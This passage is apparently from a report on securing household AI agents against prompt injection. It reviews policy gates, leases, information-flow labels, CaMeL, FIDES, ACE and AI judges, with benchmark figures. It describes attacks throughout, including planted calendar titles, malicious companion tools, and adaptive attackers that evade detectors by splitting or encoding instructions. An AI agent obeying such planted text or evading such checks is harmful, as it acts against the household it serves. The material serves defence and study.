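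If the user asks "What is on today?", such a system could permit reading the calendar and nothing else. The calendar attack could not open the window during that request, because no rule would allow it. But the attack was set to run when the user later said "thanks". To block it, the system would need to keep the old policy in force or write an equally narrow one for that reply.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office-style tasks with files and email, averaging five runs.

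| Rules | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, no changes to anything | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Generated for each request | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The comparison is a little unfair to fixed rules. Every task required changing something, so a rule against all changes was bound to score zero, and the researchers didn't test a carefully written fixed policy like the household's. The security result is also limited to one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca correctly blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

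Progent now uses generated rules too, and its tests are larger. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended action happens) fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with generated rules and to zero with rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand. Most of the model's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. A person who already knew which tools to trust could exclude the malicious ones. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because rules about tools can't prevent a bad choice among permitted options.

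Tasks often turn out to need more permissions halfway through, so Progent's model can propose new rules after reading a tool's output, which may contain an injection. A program called a solver then works through the logic of both sets of rules to check whether the new set permits any call that the old one blocked. If it does, the change needs approval. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Only 6% of changes in AgentDojo needed approval. The 1.0% figure comes from runs in which every such change was approved, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate was zero.

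Having a model generate the rules saves developers some writing, but people are still responsible for them. With Conseca, a developer has to decide which context to trust, and someone has to check that the model's reasons match its rules. Models also make mistakes about household tasks. When asked to write AgentSpec rules, OpenAI's o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, and failed to recognise that a kettle full of wine shouldn't go on the stove. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers write rules in advance for the different intentions a user might have.

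The most realistic arrangement for a household is probably for the hub's developers to maintain rules for common devices, the household to set the numerical limits and bans, and a model to write narrower rules for unusual requests. Progent supports layered rules, and the model's rules cannot override an explicit ban or permission in a higher layer. The permanent rules should therefore permit only routine actions.

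### HearthNet's leases

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a smart-home system in which every change to a device requires a lease. A lease is a short-lived permission for one agent to perform one kind of action on a stated device within stated limits. A root agent, which corresponds to the planner, issues leases to manager agents, each responsible for a group of devices.

Each lease has seven fields. For the window, they might contain:

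| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent that may use it | Device agent |
| Device or type of device | Living-room window |
| Operation and limits | Open by up to 10 cm |
| Version of the home's recorded state | The version current at 10:15 |
| Version of the policy | The version behind the decision |
| Expiry time | 10:16 |
| Reason, in words | A resident asked for fresh air and confirmed |

The two version fields refer to a shared record in Git, a system programmers use to track changes, which gives every saved version an identifier. A lease issued for one state of the home becomes invalid when that state is out of date, even if the lease's time limit hasn't passed.

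A request goes through four stages:

1. Ground. The agent that receives the request loads the current device states, the policy and the latest version identifier. It doesn't rely on what it remembers from an earlier conversation.
2. Propose. The root agent divides the request into tasks, and the managers turn these into specific device actions. Nothing moves yet.
3. Verify and grant. The root agent checks that each action reflects the current state, fits what the user now wants and complies with the policy. It then issues a lease for each action that passes.
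4. Execute and record. The manager sends the command and the lease to an adapter, a small fixed program that controls the device. The adapter rejects the command if the lease is missing, expired, outdated or too narrow. A separate record-keeping agent stores the result.

The trial used four agents on separate machines and about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. To test the leases, the researchers restarted a manager agent and had it repeat a command from before the restart, with the old version identifier and lease. The system rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. Checking a lease nearly always took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. In a separate test of the request "I'm working from home today", the system completed four of five runs, with a median time of eight seconds. The other run failed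 because the phone agent misidentified an app icon.

Five trials are too few on their own to rule out a high failure rate. A check that failed 40% of the time would still pass five in a row about once in 13 attempts. Such a high rate is unlikely here, because comparing version identifiers is simple, predictable work.

A bigger limitation is that Zhan and colleagues assumed agents might crash, but excluded compromised agents and deliberate replay attacks from the trial. HearthNet's root agent is a language model, and it is the only component that can issue leases. In the calendar attack, the planted text ended up in the planner's context. If similar text reached the root agent's context, the agent could issue a valid lease for the window, and the adapter would accept it. The example household can keep the seven fields, but the gate should issue the leases from the written policy, and the planner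 should only be able to request them.

### When a call changes meaning after the check

Suppose the gate holds a call to open the window by "10", meaning 10 centimetres, until a resident approves it. Before they do, the window's software updates, and "10" now means the tenth step of ten, or fully open. When the resident approves, the gate sends the same call it checked, and the window opens fully even though the call passed every rule.

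*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that, in real software, the effect of a tool call can change while the call awaits approval, even if the call itself doesn't. If a call to GitHub's MCP tools doesn't specify a code repository's visibility, version 1.4 creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. If an operator returns to version 1.3 while such a call awaits approval, the code that would have been private becomes public. In another experiment, a hosted model produced a call with no recipient, and the researchers changed the tool's default recipient while the call was held for permission. All 12 held calls went to the new recipient.

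Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the model was offered when it produced the call. The record can also name one replacement version, but only if an analysis shows that this call would stay within what the user approved. Nobody can add another version to the record later. To test the remedy, Kim and Kang retired version 1.4 while six approved calls were waiting. Three specified a private repository, so they were safe on version 1.3, and three didn't specify the visibility.

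| Treatment of the waiting calls | Safe calls completed | Calls that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reject the replacement for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Accept the replacement for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The full method requires an expert to analyse each tool's source code, as Kim and Kang did for four developer products. A household can use the simplest treatment in the table, which is to accept only the original version and ask the resident again after an update, which takes one more tap. Spelling out every argument also helps, as the private repositories show, but an older Microsoft Azure tool in the same study ignored the relevant argument.

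Cloud services are harder to check, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its description. Kim and Kang found this in two of the products they tested. The gate can't detect such a change before the call runs, but it can read the window's position afterwards, close the window if it has opened too far and alert the household.

### Harmful chains of permitted calls

Under rule 6, the mail-and-calendar agent may read events and send mail to anyone in the address book. Suppose a planted instruction makes it look up when the family is away and send the dates to a former friend who is still in the address book. Each call follows the rules, but together they let a possible burglar know when the house will be empty. *AGATE* calls this a compositional attack, in which individually legitimate steps cause harm through their order, arguments and authorisation. The same problem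 can arise without an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats it as possible whenever separately authorised calls add up to more than anyone meant to permit.

To prevent this, a gate has to keep a history of calls instead of judging each one in isolation. In Sapien, which extends the Conseca approach, a model writes a policy that specifies permitted sequences of calls. For "Tell the dentist that two o'clock is fine", the policy could require the agent to read the appointment first, then permit one email to the address in that appointment. The gate saves the appointment and checks the email's address against it. The former friend's address doesn't match, so the gate blocks the email.

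To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looked for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in AgentDojo, depending on the model that wrote them, while a plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. The researchers also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, for which they designed attacks that misuse the tools the task itself needs. Sapien ruled out 62% to 85% of these attacks, and the lists ruled out 22% to 35%.

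Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text. The policy can ensure that the email goes to the dentist, but it can't reliably detect whether the message also mentions the family's holiday. Vague requests leave gaps too. If the address book contains two people called Bob, a policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

In a home, the history has to cover all the agents, because one may read the planted text and another act on it. If the mail and device agents had separate gates, each gate would have only half of the sequence. Shi and colleagues tested a single set of rules across a coordinator and six specialist agents, and the rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without them.

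Sapien is also slow. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, and most of the time went into writing the rules. A minute is too long to wait for a light to turn on, so the household can keep fixed rules for lights and heating, where one call rarely depends on another. It can generate sequences for requests that involve sending mail, where an extra minute matters less.

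## Tracing whether a command came from the household or from outside content

A resident's request for fresh air and an order planted in a calendar title both lead to the same call to open the window. The gate's fixed rules can't separate the two cases, because the calls differ only in what caused them.

The wording of outside text also can't show whether an instruction in it is legitimate. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is just part of the content if the user asked for a summary. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines outside text as an injection attack when it is an attempt to influence a decision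 that its source has no authority to make. For example, a dentist's receptionist may decide when the appointment is, but has no authority over the window.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control, a computer security method decades older than language models, labels data and works out the labels of everything derived from it. An integrity label records whether outsiders could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The basic rule is that an output carries the most restrictive label of its inputs.

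In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Combining trusted data with other trusted data gives a trusted result (T ⊔ T = T), but combining it with untrusted data gives an untrusted one (T ⊔ U = U). Confidentiality labels can list who may read each piece of data, and only people on every list may read the combined result. If Anna and Ben may read one note, and Ben and Clara another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

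Nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context produced its next step, so the cautious choice is to give each output the combined label of the whole context. Security researchers call a label that spreads this way taint. This approach catches the delayed calendar attack because the planted title makes the planner's context untrusted, and the context is still untrusted a turn later, when the user says "thanks".

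The strictest policy allows a tool call only if the choice to make it and all its arguments are labelled trusted. A household needs a slightly looser policy, which allows a protected action only if the choice to take it rests on trusted input and each argument is either trusted or within bounds the household set beforehand. A similar rule for confidentiality lets data leave only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it. If only the family may read the holiday dates, the mail agent can't send them to a former friend, even one in the address book.

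With an ordinary agent, these rules block many legitimate tasks. Once the planner has read out the day's events, it can't open the window for anyone in that conversation. When Costa and colleagues tested a basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, enforcing the policies cut its completion rate from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on messaging tasks. The CaMeL, FIDES and ACE designs reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

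### CaMeL: a plan written before the mail is opened

CaMeL dates from 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees an email, a calendar title or any other untrusted result.
2. The planning model writes a short Python program that fixes which tools to call, in what order, and where each result goes.
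3. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables, out of the planning model's sight.
4. When the program needs to make sense of free text, such as finding a time in an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
5. The interpreter tracks where each variable's contents came from and checks the security policy before every tool call.

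Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. For "What is on today?", the program would read the calendar and prepare a reply. If an event title contains an instruction to open a window, the program treats it as text in a variable. When the user later says "thanks", the protection holds only if the system keeps its earlier reply, which quotes the title, out of the planning model's context.

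In early tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. But those tests used one agent, and the example household has four. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator correctly stored the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into a request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's instructions and added the email to its program.

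The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. Across the multi-agent benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and none with multi-CaMeL. The gap between the last two figures is small, but the database attack takes a route close to the one a home planner uses whenever it passes a calendar result to the device agent, so the label showing where text came from has to stay attached when the text moves between agents.

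### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

A complete program written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the last one found. FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model continue step by step:

1. Each tool result arrives with labels, which can differ between fields. An event's start time and its title can have separate labels.
2. If a field would make the model's context less trusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
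3. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading it.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask an isolated model without tools. It can also restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list.
5. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels of the choice and the arguments.

The restriction on answers matters because a yes or a no can't contain a planted paragraph. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may therefore allow a consequential action based on such an answer. This goes too far for a protected action. If the question is whether the plumber wants the window open, an attacker can get it opened with a single false "yes".

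In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and found that the policies allowed those actions. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
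|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the loss in every category except travel, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger o1 model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

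The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where attacks could come from. A household has to work this out from its own list of inputs. A list made in 2025 that omitted phone notifications would have left open the route that SafeBreach later used.

Labels also don't show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without opening the hidden subject lines, the agent decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the amounts were trusted data.

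### ACE: a plan made without seeing the apps

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the tools' descriptions. That is a lot to assume of a supermarket's tools. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, remove the assumption by splitting the work into three phases:

1. Abstract planning. A model sees only the user's request. It invents the apps it would like to have, such as one that reads a calendar and one that sets the heating, and writes a program around them in a restricted form of Python.
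2. Concrete planning. Another model matches the invented apps with installed ones and judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't argue against using another. Software then checks whether the finished plan would send data to an app without clearance for it. It rejects such a plan before anything runs.
3. Execution. Each app runs in its own container, with only the data and permissions it needs. The program treats whatever the app returns as data of a declared type.

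In one test, a user asked two taxi apps for a fare. One of them, a malicious app, returned a sentence telling the assistant to quote a false, higher price for its rival. ACE expected a number, so it reported an error for the malicious app and gave the rival's real fare.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, ACE never ran an attacker's app in 1,054 cases. It called the apps the task needed in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. This is weak evidence of usefulness, because the apps were simple simulations and nobody checked the answers. On a separate benchmark that checked the results of multi-step tasks, ACE got 80% to 100% of them right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. These runs averaged 11 to 21 seconds, which is tolerable for adjusting the heating but slow for turning on a light.

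ACE handles one request at a time and is not designed for conversations with follow-up requests. Li, Mallick and colleagues also say that Python is too complex for them to give a formal guarantee of data privacy.

### Tools that take or alter each other's data

ACE can still choose the wrong app. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that pose as helpers for other tools. One example offers to convert company names into stock-market symbols. An agent looking for financial news calls the helper first, because the news tool needs a symbol. In one run, a tool of this kind replaced Netflix's symbol with Nike's, so the agent would have looked up the wrong company. The researchers call this polluting. In another attack, called harvesting, the helper requests information it doesn't need, such as the user's address, and the agent supplies it.

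The tests covered 66 real tools from two popular agent frameworks, with malicious companion tools generated for each. The companion tools inserted themselves into the work of 75% of the tools, harvested data from 72% and polluted the data of 68%. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts, so these figures measure the share of tools that are vulnerable, not how often an attack succeeds.

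The same researchers attacked ACE's taxi example. They gave a malicious fare tool a description that closely resembled the app ACE tends to invent, and ACE chose it every time. Judging each pair separately prevents an app's description from hurting its rivals' chances of being chosen, but the description can still improve the app's own chances.

A household can reduce this risk by treating the output of every outside tool as untrusted, including tools that only convert or check something. If a heating tool returned 35 degrees, the household's temperature limits would still apply. Data harvesting is harder to stop. For example, a delivery tool needs the home address, and a label that permits the tool to read the address can't control what the tool's owner does with it afterwards.

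### Newer measurements and their cost

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far, covering 90 office, software and marketplace cases, 1,433 attacks and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Their attacks corrupt the task the agent is already doing, for example by changing the amount of a refund, rather than giving it a new task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
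|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent's generated rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success but also by far the lowest usefulness, and these are connected because an agent that completes one task in eight has few chances to do harm. Zhang and colleagues also wrote strict policies for CaMeL that required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. This rule is right for these attacks, but it probably stopped many legitimate tasks too.

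The models in that comparison are now old, and better ones may lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from multi-CaMeL shrinks as models improve and is modest for the strongest. However, Chang and colleagues tested the original CaMeL with GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer but inexpensive model, on 40 attacks designed to be on topic and conditional. CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With a defence that uses a model to find and delete injections, 7.5% of the attacks got through and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. That second defence might be the better choice for an agent that orders groceries, but not for one that controls a window.

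CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness more when a home runs a small model on its own hardware. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 on undefended agents. But CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks when there was no attack, while undefended agents completed 59.4%, and it used more than three times as much text per task. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs.

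CapLite, their alternative, doesn't ask the model to write any security rules. Instead, code reads the tools' definitions and works out which arguments decide whom or what an action affects. The model settles the list of actions before it reads any outside data. If one of those arguments doesn't appear in the user's request, the system asks the user to confirm it. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks while using less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL. The test counted every question to the user as a failure, although a resident may want to be asked.

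Using only part of such a design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL on coding agents. This version derived a fixed policy from the user's request and checked commands against it, but left out the interpreter and the second model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before.

Unlike the tasks in these benchmarks, requests in a home repeat, so the hub's developers could write and test the programs for heating, lights and windows once. A model would then only have to recognise which program the resident wants. That would avoid most of the failed programs. It wouldn't help with unusual requests, but a household could accept the hub asking a question or refusing in those cases.

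### "Warm the house before my first meeting"

Suppose a resident asks in the evening for the living-room thermostat to be set to 20 degrees an hour before tomorrow's first event. The request requires reading the calendar, which strangers can write to. The planner can still fix the whole plan from the resident's words: read tomorrow's events, take the earliest start time, subtract an hour, and set the thermostat to 20 degrees at that time.

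1. The calendar service returns start times and titles in separate fields. Ordinary code compares the times and picks the parents' meeting at 08:30. No model has to read a title.
2. The code subtracts an hour and gets 07:30. This value is untrusted, because it derives from an event that someone outside the household may have created.
3. The planner's software holds the request until 07:30, since the household's rules forbid agents to write schedules in the hub.
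4. At 07:30 the device agent makes the call, and the gate checks both the fixed rules and the labels.

| Part of the call | Source | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to set the heating | Resident's request | Trusted | Passes |
| Living-room thermostat | Household settings | Trusted | Passes |
| 20 degrees | Household settings | Trusted | Passes |
| Start at 07:30 | Calendar | Untrusted | Passes, because it is between 05:00 and 22:00 |

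An attacker who sends an invitation for six in the morning can make the heating start at five. This wastes some gas, which is the most the household has agreed to risk. An invitation for three in the morning would start the heating at two, so the gate blocks the call and the heating follows its usual timetable. If the attacker uses the invitation's title to ask for an open window, nothing happens, because the plan has no step that opens one.

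The word "meeting" complicates this slightly. If the calendar also lists bin collections, the system has to read event titles to tell which events are meetings. A model without tools can do this if it is only allowed to pick one of the listed events. A planted title could make it pick the wrong event, but the result would still be a start time within the same bounds.

The 20 degrees must come from settings that only residents can edit. Chang and colleagues warn that an instruction planted in an agent's saved memory can later pass for trusted guidance. The planner's saved memory therefore needs to keep each item's source label. If the software that stores a note drops the label, the planner can later mistake a stranger's sentence for a household preference.

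### "Do what the plumber's email says"

The plumber's email asks the household to turn the heating down to 16 degrees and open the living-room window before the visit at ten. This time the planner can't write its plan before reading the email, because the email specifies the actions. If it reads the email, its decision to open the window depends on untrusted text, and the gate has to block the call even if the plumber is genuine. FIDES failed in the same way in its banking tests, where many tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues consider most of those failures intended behaviour.

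A refusal will look like a fault to the resident, who did ask for this, and there is an argument on the resident's side. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that a user can delegate trust to outside content, for example by telling an agent to follow a recipe. The actions in the recipe then have the user's authority, within the scope of what the user delegated.

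An instruction to follow a recipe has a fairly clear scope, but an instruction to do "what the email says" could cover almost anything. The resident may not have read the whole email, and it may not come from the apparent sender. Mail systems can often verify the sender's domain, but they can't detect whether a burglar has broken into the plumber's account. Residents should therefore be able to delegate routine actions this way, but not protected ones.

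A model without tools can turn the email into proposed actions from a fixed list, each with a device, a value and a time. The gate can allow the heating change because it is within the household's limits. For the window, the software prompts the resident in its own words rather than the email's: "Open the living-room window by 10 cm at 09:45?" If the resident agrees, the decision is then based on a trusted answer. If the email also contained a request to unlock the front door, the gate would block it without prompting the resident, because the household's rules forbid it.

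### False data within the permitted bounds

A resident says, "Warm the house if it's cold." The device maker's service reports 12 degrees indoors, although the real temperature is 19, and the device agent sets the heating to 21. The resident chose the action and the setting is within the limits, so the call passes, even though the agent carried out the request using a wrong temperature.

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure attacks like this one. In one case, a buyer's evidence lists a refund of $1,074.99, while the platform's record shows that only $899.99 was authorised. They wrote several versions of each attack, some with a direct order and others with a false claim, for instance about the current state of affairs or the rules that apply. Without a defence, direct orders succeeded in 15.0% of trials and false claims about the current state in 18.6%. The filter that deletes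 suspicious text reduced the success rate of direct orders to 2.4%, but that of false claims only to 12.1%, because a false number looks like any other number. Progent's rules hardly helped because the corrupted call used a tool that the task needed.

Labels do help if a trusted source has the same fact. A policy can require the refund to come from the platform's record, or the indoor temperature to come from a thermometer connected directly to the hub. The household should set such requirements wherever it can. Sometimes the outsider is the only source, as the dentist's receptionist is for the time of an appointment. Zhang and colleagues call a false statement of that kind misinformation rather than injection, and catching it usually takes independent evidence.

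Qu and colleagues include this problem in a broader standard, which they call intent-to-execution integrity. It has four conditions:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the destinations its origin permits.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant persuasion in the data doesn't change the agent's decisions.
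- Tool integrity: each tool does only what it claims to do.

They define judgment integrity as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data it has to read, and δ any added text that shouldn't affect a correct answer. They conclude from analysis, not new experiments, that CaMeL fully meets the conditions on instructions and data flow but neither of the other two. None of the 11 defences they reviewed fully meets either of those two.

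The shopping agent's judgment is hard to protect because the agent has to read product reviews to choose between two brands of coffee. The household can't hide the reviews from the part of the system that makes the choice. A seller who plants glowing reviews may get the order, even though every label correctly records where the text came from. The household still has the protection of the agent's $90 weekly spending limit.

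## Deciding doubtful commands with AI judges and household confirmation

Source labels don't stop a seller's planted reviews, and the labels themselves can be wrong. Television dialogue picked up by a microphone becomes the same kind of text as a resident's request, so the software may label it as trusted. An email from a relative's account may have been sent by someone else using the relative's laptop. Chang and colleagues name insiders and mislabelled sources as cases that labels can't settle, so something has to judge the content. In a home, that can be another AI model or a person.

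### What an AI judge receives

An injection classifier is a model that estimates whether incoming text contains a planted instruction. An action reviewer is a model that decides whether a proposed tool call should go ahead. Anthropic combines the two in the "auto mode" of its agent products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, so an attack has to get past both.

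In the calendar attack, an injection classifier would receive the event title, which is suspicious because the title of a dentist's appointment would not normally mention windows. An action reviewer would receive the call to open the window. If it also received the resident's last word, "thanks", it could detect that nobody had asked to open the window.

It is less clear whether the reviewer should also read the event title. Text planted there could steer the reviewer as well as the agent, but without the title the reviewer can't tell whether the plumber's email justifies turning down the heating. For protected actions, the household should give the reviewer only the resident's words and the proposed call, and accept that it will sometimes flag a legitimate request.

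Classifiers miss some malicious instructions, and attackers can plan for this. Chang and colleagues describe instructions split across several messages, each of which looks harmless to a filter that checks one message at a time. An agent may also be able to process a language or encoding that the filter can't. And an instruction can depend on a condition, such as a later request to pay an invoice, so a test without that condition may not detect it.

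A simple classifier adds little delay. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) built a three-layer defence with a filter for incoming text, clearer boundaries in the model's instructions and a check on the answer. The filter added 23 milliseconds to each retrieval and the final check 45 milliseconds to each answer, about 2% of the total time with GPT-4. Together, the three layers cut attack success from 73.2% to 8.7%, but the tests used models that are now several generations old and attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

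False alarms are a bigger problem. The full defence flagged 5.7% of harmless texts, mostly ones that contained something like an instruction. Household mail is full of instructions, such as "leave the parcel with the neighbour". At 300 messages a week, the defence would raise about 17 false alarms a week, or nearly 900 a year. If one planted message arrived in that year and the filter caught it, roughly one alarm in 900 would be real, and a resident would have stopped reading them long before the year ended.

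The software should therefore handle most alarms without asking the resident. It can keep the flagged message away from the planner and leave the original in the mailbox for the resident to read. It should never treat untrusted text as trusted just because a judge approved it, since an attacker would then only have to fool the judge. The gate can use a judge only to block further calls, in addition to those the rules already block.

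AI judges are well suited to checking outgoing email, because fixed rules can check the recipient but not the meaning of the text. A judge can often detect that a draft gives away the family's holiday dates, for example, and holding back a harmless email for a few minutes does little damage.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

The agent's own model is also a kind of judge, since it can ignore an instruction it finds in an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, says the agents included smart-home controllers.

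Gray Swan now uses attacks from such contests as a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
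| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Best model from another company (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

Models differ enough to affect which assistant a household should choose. Failure rates also vary by type of agent. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 4.1% when operating a computer through the screen, 0.3% when programming and 0.0% when calling tools. A shopping agent that calls a supermarket's tools may therefore be safer than one that clicks through the supermarket's website.

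OpenAI's results show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when attackers typed into the chat and a higher one when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its newer September model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figures are also one version old. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

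An attacker who can easily repeat an attempt may eventually succeed even if each attempt rarely works. Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 individual trials, or about 0.07%. If every attempt had that chance of success independently of the others, someone who sent the household one such invitation a day would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. A real attacker's invitations may be less effective than those in the trials, but the attacker may also send more than one a day.

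### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Almost any detector can look perfect when it is tested on a fixed set of attacks. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences in which extra AI agents screened the input or checked the output. Both cut attack success from 20–30% to zero. But a simple filter for known patterns also cut it to zero, and the researchers had taken those patterns from their own collection of attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the filter would stop new ones.

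An attacker who can try again will rephrase whatever the detector caught. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) on this point. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers proposing the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, show that detectors can still help. Shade learns from repeated attempts and had 200 at each of 40 programming scenarios. The newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

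| Attacker and model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken at least once with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1. But they made almost no difference to an attacker who needed only one success, since the number of broken scenarios fell from 38 to 36. The second result is more relevant to a household worried about its window.

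These conditions are harsh, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The programming results also depend heavily on which model answered. A cybersecurity filter passed about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in the tests with the newer Shade, every successful attack came through that older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A home assistant that switches to a cheaper model at busy times without telling the user could have the same weakness.

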